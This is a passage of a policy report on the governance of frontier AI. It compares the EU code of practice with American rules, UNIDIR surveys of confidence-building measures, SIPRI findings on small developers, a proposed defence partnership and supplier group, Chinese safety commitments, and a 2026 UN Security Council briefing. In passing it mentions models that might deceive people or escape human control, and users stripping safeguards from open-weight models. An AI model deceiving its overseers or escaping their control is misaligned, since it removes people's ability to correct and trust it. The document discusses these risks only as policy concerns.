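| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them to the Commission | The company |
| Who can read the framework | The public | The Commission in full; the public may get a summary | The public, with some redactions |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

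The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. That is more than a company would save by skipping a risk assessment.

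These powers also let the Commission insist on seeing an American model even if Washington would prefer otherwise. British testers had no such right when the White House asked American companies to hold back their models. But the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer offers only to American partners, or an unreleased research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. European officials must also keep what they learn confidential, so Chinese officials gain little from their access.

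Companies had published their frameworks, but the European code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator with the full text can ask better questions than a journalist with a polished version. However, states outside the EU would see less if companies decided that giving the full text to the regulator was enough.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act by other means. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories.

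### What states say they would accept

A European rule binds only companies that do business in Europe. Measures that rival states could rely on need agreement among governments. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, Ioana Puscas (2024) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked a group of governments what they might accept. She sorts existing confidence-building measures (CBMs) for cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons into actions to take and actions to avoid. The first group contains transparency measures, such as warning other states before moving a satellite dangerously close to theirs, and cooperation measures, such as naming a contact point. The second contains constraints, such as a limit on the number of large military exercises a state may hold.

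States have promoted constraints less often in multilateral talks than in regional or bilateral ones. Publishing a frontier safety framework is a form of transparency, while a promise in it to stop at a threshold is a constraint. Governments may find it much easier to agree on publication than on the threshold.

Puscas suggests that states first discuss which risks worry them, then decide what a measure should achieve, who must take part and who will pay. They could start with something narrow, such as a database of incidents, and add to it later. She also takes a test from a 2013 report by a UN expert group on outer space. For each measure, states should ask who will carry it out, what they will do, and why, when and how, then ask the same questions about proving that it was done. An AI company's framework passes the first half of this test fairly well, but outside the EU few people can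 confirm that the company follows it.

In May 2024 UNIDIR brought together delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score ten proposals, some of them in two versions. They rated each for political acceptability and likely impact, both on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The table shows some of the average scores.

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
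| Share good practice on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold Track 2 exchanges among scientists and scholars | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Discuss scenarios that might escalate, military to military | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates thought that agreed principles for high-risk uses would achieve the most, but found them less acceptable than national strategies, which require few concessions to other states. Puscas gives much the same explanation. The average scores are close together and she does not say how many delegates voted, so small differences mean little. The low score for a UN expert group is a clearer result. Some states feared the group would duplicate other talks, and small delegations often lack the staff for another set of meetings.

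Industry has only a minor role in this account. One view at the workshop was that dual-use AI calls for more kinds of interaction, "including with industry", but none of the ten proposals gives companies a defined job. Puscas's history of outer space suggests that companies may then act on their own. States took so long to agree on measures for space that satellite companies, which had investments to protect, began to write best practices themselves. She calls these "unofficial CBMs", a description that also fits the first safety frameworks.

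Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention do not submit the yearly forms on their biological facilities, and some may report no major change despite large advances in their biotechnology industry. A government that never asked its AI developers what they had built could submit an equally reassuring and uninformative form about AI.

### Companies at the talks on military AI

UNIDIR gave companies a larger role in a separate project, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which it launched with Microsoft in March 2024. The roundtable brings together company staff, scholars and other specialists from different regions. A follow-up policy brief in September 2024 set out six priorities for governing military AI, including trust-building, better data practices and control of a system throughout its life. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't commit the companies or any state to a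 particular action.

Companies have had a similar role at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Company representatives could attend and speak, but governments endorsed the resulting documents. Only states can join the American Political Declaration on military AI. If an army adapts a developer's model for targeting, the developer therefore has no duties under the summit documents or the declaration.

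The summits also leave out much of what the companies make. Boulanin and his co-authors observe that REAIM and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on military systems, while negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, excluded military uses. Neither set of talks paid much attention to civilian models that an attacker could turn into weapons, although this is the central problem with dual-use AI.

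### What smaller developers told SIPRI

To examine that problem, Boulanin and colleagues spoke to people who build civilian AI. Between 2022 and 2025 they held six closed-door roundtables with companies, five workshops with graduate students and other meetings. Small and medium-sized firms commonly said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. These firms also felt much less able than the largest companies to deal with such concerns, and typically had no staff who could work out a policy. Students often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security.

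SIPRI describes some of this evidence as anecdotal and gives no percentage. Firms that accept an invitation to discuss peace and security are probably more interested in the subject than those that decline, so the sample may make small developers look better prepared than they are.

Only a dozen large companies write frontier safety frameworks, so the practice doesn't cover many tools that can be misused. Just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, someone circulated a fake recording in which a pro-European candidate appeared to discuss electoral fraud. He lost to a Russia-friendly opponent, though analysts still disagree about whether the recording affected the result, and nobody has established that Russia was involved. Many firms sell voice-cloning software, and most of them have never written a frontier safety framework.

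Large companies do much more, but Boulanin and his co-authors find their efforts inconsistent. The companies' terms of use can make it practically impossible for independent researchers to test a released model by attacking it. Companies can also prepare for some kinds of misuse and miss others. Before releasing early versions of its GPT models, OpenAI tested for malicious software and political deception but did not expect spam promoting a dubious medical product.

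The SIPRI paper concludes that self-governance will not be enough. A company that tests carefully pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to others, and a careless competitor can sell its product sooner. The paper calls for governments to set minimum standards, pay for independent testing and help small firms meet the standards.

### A defence partnership and a suppliers' group

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much closer relationship between governments and the largest developers. It calls for the United States and its allies to find out what hostile states could do with the most advanced models, including models that no company would want to sell. Its other two authors are Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jason Matheny, who was head of the research organisation RAND.

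The partnership would start with the American and British testing institutes. Their staff would evaluate commercial products and also train or alter models to be dangerous, to develop countermeasures and learn the signs that an enemy was doing the same. Companies have little commercial reason to do this work, and governments lack the computing power and skilled staff. An intermediary would protect each company's secrets from its competitors and keep some distance from regulators, whose involvement might discourage companies from speaking openly.

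Companies would contribute scarce engineers and computing time. In return, they might get long-term contracts, faster permits for data centres and help defending those centres. Zelikow and colleagues add that governments should stop companies from using this support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The American president could force companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, but Zelikow and colleagues prefer terms that let the companies prosper.

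They also describe how voluntary practice could become law without legislators. The testing institutes would first publish guidance. When someone sues an AI company, the court has to decide whether the company behaved reasonably, and judges often consult expert analyses and industry standards to do so. A company that had followed the guidance would have a good defence, and one that had ignored a warning of catastrophic risk could face ruinous damages. Formal technical standards would come later.

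Zelikow and his co-authors also propose a wider group, around the defence partnership, of countries that supply the hardware for advanced AI. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate this supply chain outside China. In one version, which they think worth considering but do not endorse, leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe AI with states that accepted safeguards at home, and suppliers could withhold hardware from those that refused. This follows President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace initiative, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to use it for weapons. China could join the suppliers' group if it set up its own testing institute.

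Open-weight models are a serious difficulty for this plan. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which suppliers can count and withhold, but running a released model takes far fewer. Zelikow and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can remove its safeguards or train it further on dangerous material. They therefore want developers to keep the weights of frontier models private unless an independent body has tested the models. They expect such restrictions to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but not prevent it.

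Restrictions would also hinder defenders. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself", citing his company's use of a Chinese model during the July attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his example is still good. Testing before release could take such uses into account, as long as testers compare how much a model helps defenders with how much it helps attackers.

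Chinese participation is harder to arrange now than the plan assumed. The main thing a suppliers' group could offer China is dependable access to advanced chips, and Washington tightened its restrictions on them in November 2026. Chinese developers have built strong models under earlier restrictions. The better they do without foreign hardware, the less reason Beijing has to accept conditions in exchange for it. A group without China could still slow Chinese training, but Beijing would see it as an export-control alliance and would hardly regard its safety rules as shared norms.

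### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to create risk-management teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble the American ones of 2023, but they do not include the more demanding Seoul commitment to stop when a model's risks pass a threshold.

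The clearest Chinese thresholds came from outside these companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with early-warning levels and "red lines" for frontier risks. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the Chinese authorities released the third version of their national AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. This version updates the official classification of risks and recommends countermeasures, but these recommendations do not show what any company has agreed to do.

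Foreign officials also hear less from the heads of leading Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* notes that these executives have rarely spoken in public about models that might deceive people or escape control. Their companies may still test for such behaviour, and the executives have good reason to leave sensitive subjects to the government, so their silence is weak evidence of carelessness. But it leaves foreign analysts with little to compare with American companies' statements.

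### The Security Council briefing

Chinese companies had a chance to address this in New York. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, called a meeting on AI for 23 September 2026. Two sources told Reuters beforehand that DeepSeek would brief the Council, and one said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had also been invited. Xinhua, China's state news agency, named four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

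Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal Council meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, and South Korea chaired a third in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

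Amodei made the more specific proposals. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and a system for notifying countries of serious AI incidents.

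The ban would be the easiest to sign and would probably change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI, but has no system to verify that they comply. A new agreement would add something if it set out what governments should require of companies, such as testing a model for biological risks before release. Amodei's incident system would extend to all countries what the United States and China were about to promise each other. Its success would depend on settling the same questions about what to report and who should answer.

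Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He also told the Council that companies were not locked into a race and had slowed down before. Bengio agreed that the race was a choice and, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in it. If Altman is right that his company can slow down, competition is a poor excuse for releasing a model before its safeguards are ready.

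The governments disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted cooperation to focus on best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and arrangements for emergencies. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that the dialogue should be between governments. Limiting the dialogue in this way would exclude companies, which hold most of the information the governments would need.

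### Whose rules?

Critics charge that companies write rules to suit themselves, and the European code offers some evidence for this. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had attended dedicated workshops with the code's drafters while civil society groups had much less access. The code lets each company propose its own risk thresholds. At the Security Council, Amodei asked for tests of a kind that Anthropic already runs, and Delangue asked for more of the open models that his company hosts. Microsoft and nine governments also help to fund the UNIDIR programme behind Puscas's work.

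None of this proves that the companies got what they wanted. Meta would have had less reason to reject the code if it had been written for Meta's convenience, and Puscas's proposals give Microsoft no special role. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. A rule that burdens its supporters' competitors but not its supporters would be a better sign of capture. The thresholds deserve suspicion for this reason, since a company that sets its own can place them just above what its next model is likely to do. The Commission can challenge that choice only if its staff understand the model well enough to argue.

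States without large AI companies have a different complaint. In The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objects to receiving standards that developing countries did little to shape. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But speeches give a country little influence over a code written in Brussels or a test designed in London, and some delegations cannot spare anyone for the technical meetings where much of the detail is settled.

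Companies and their defenders reply, with good evidence, that rules written without technical knowledge fail. Puscas reports repeated criticism that advances in science could overtake the forms used under the Biological Weapons Convention. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations may also become outdated, because it counts the computing power used in training. Zelikow and his co-authors point out that developers can greatly improve a model after its initial training, so two models on the same side of the threshold may differ widely in what they can do.

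The need for expertise justifies asking companies how their models work, but not letting them decide how much risk other people should bear. Zelikow and his co-authors, who are not hostile to industry, think evaluators should inform that decision and democratic governments should make it. Government testers don't need to repeat every company test, but they must at least be able to judge whether each one was good.

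Developers also lack some of the knowledge that good rules require. Australia has no leading frontier developer, but after the Medicare breach its government knew better than OpenAI how easily a warning sent to a public inbox can go unread. Any global system for reporting AI incidents will depend on such details in nearly 200 countries. The UN already has a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, with meetings and exercises to keep it working. States could add AI incidents to those exercises and invite developers to send the test messages. A country without an AI company could then find out whether its officials answer.
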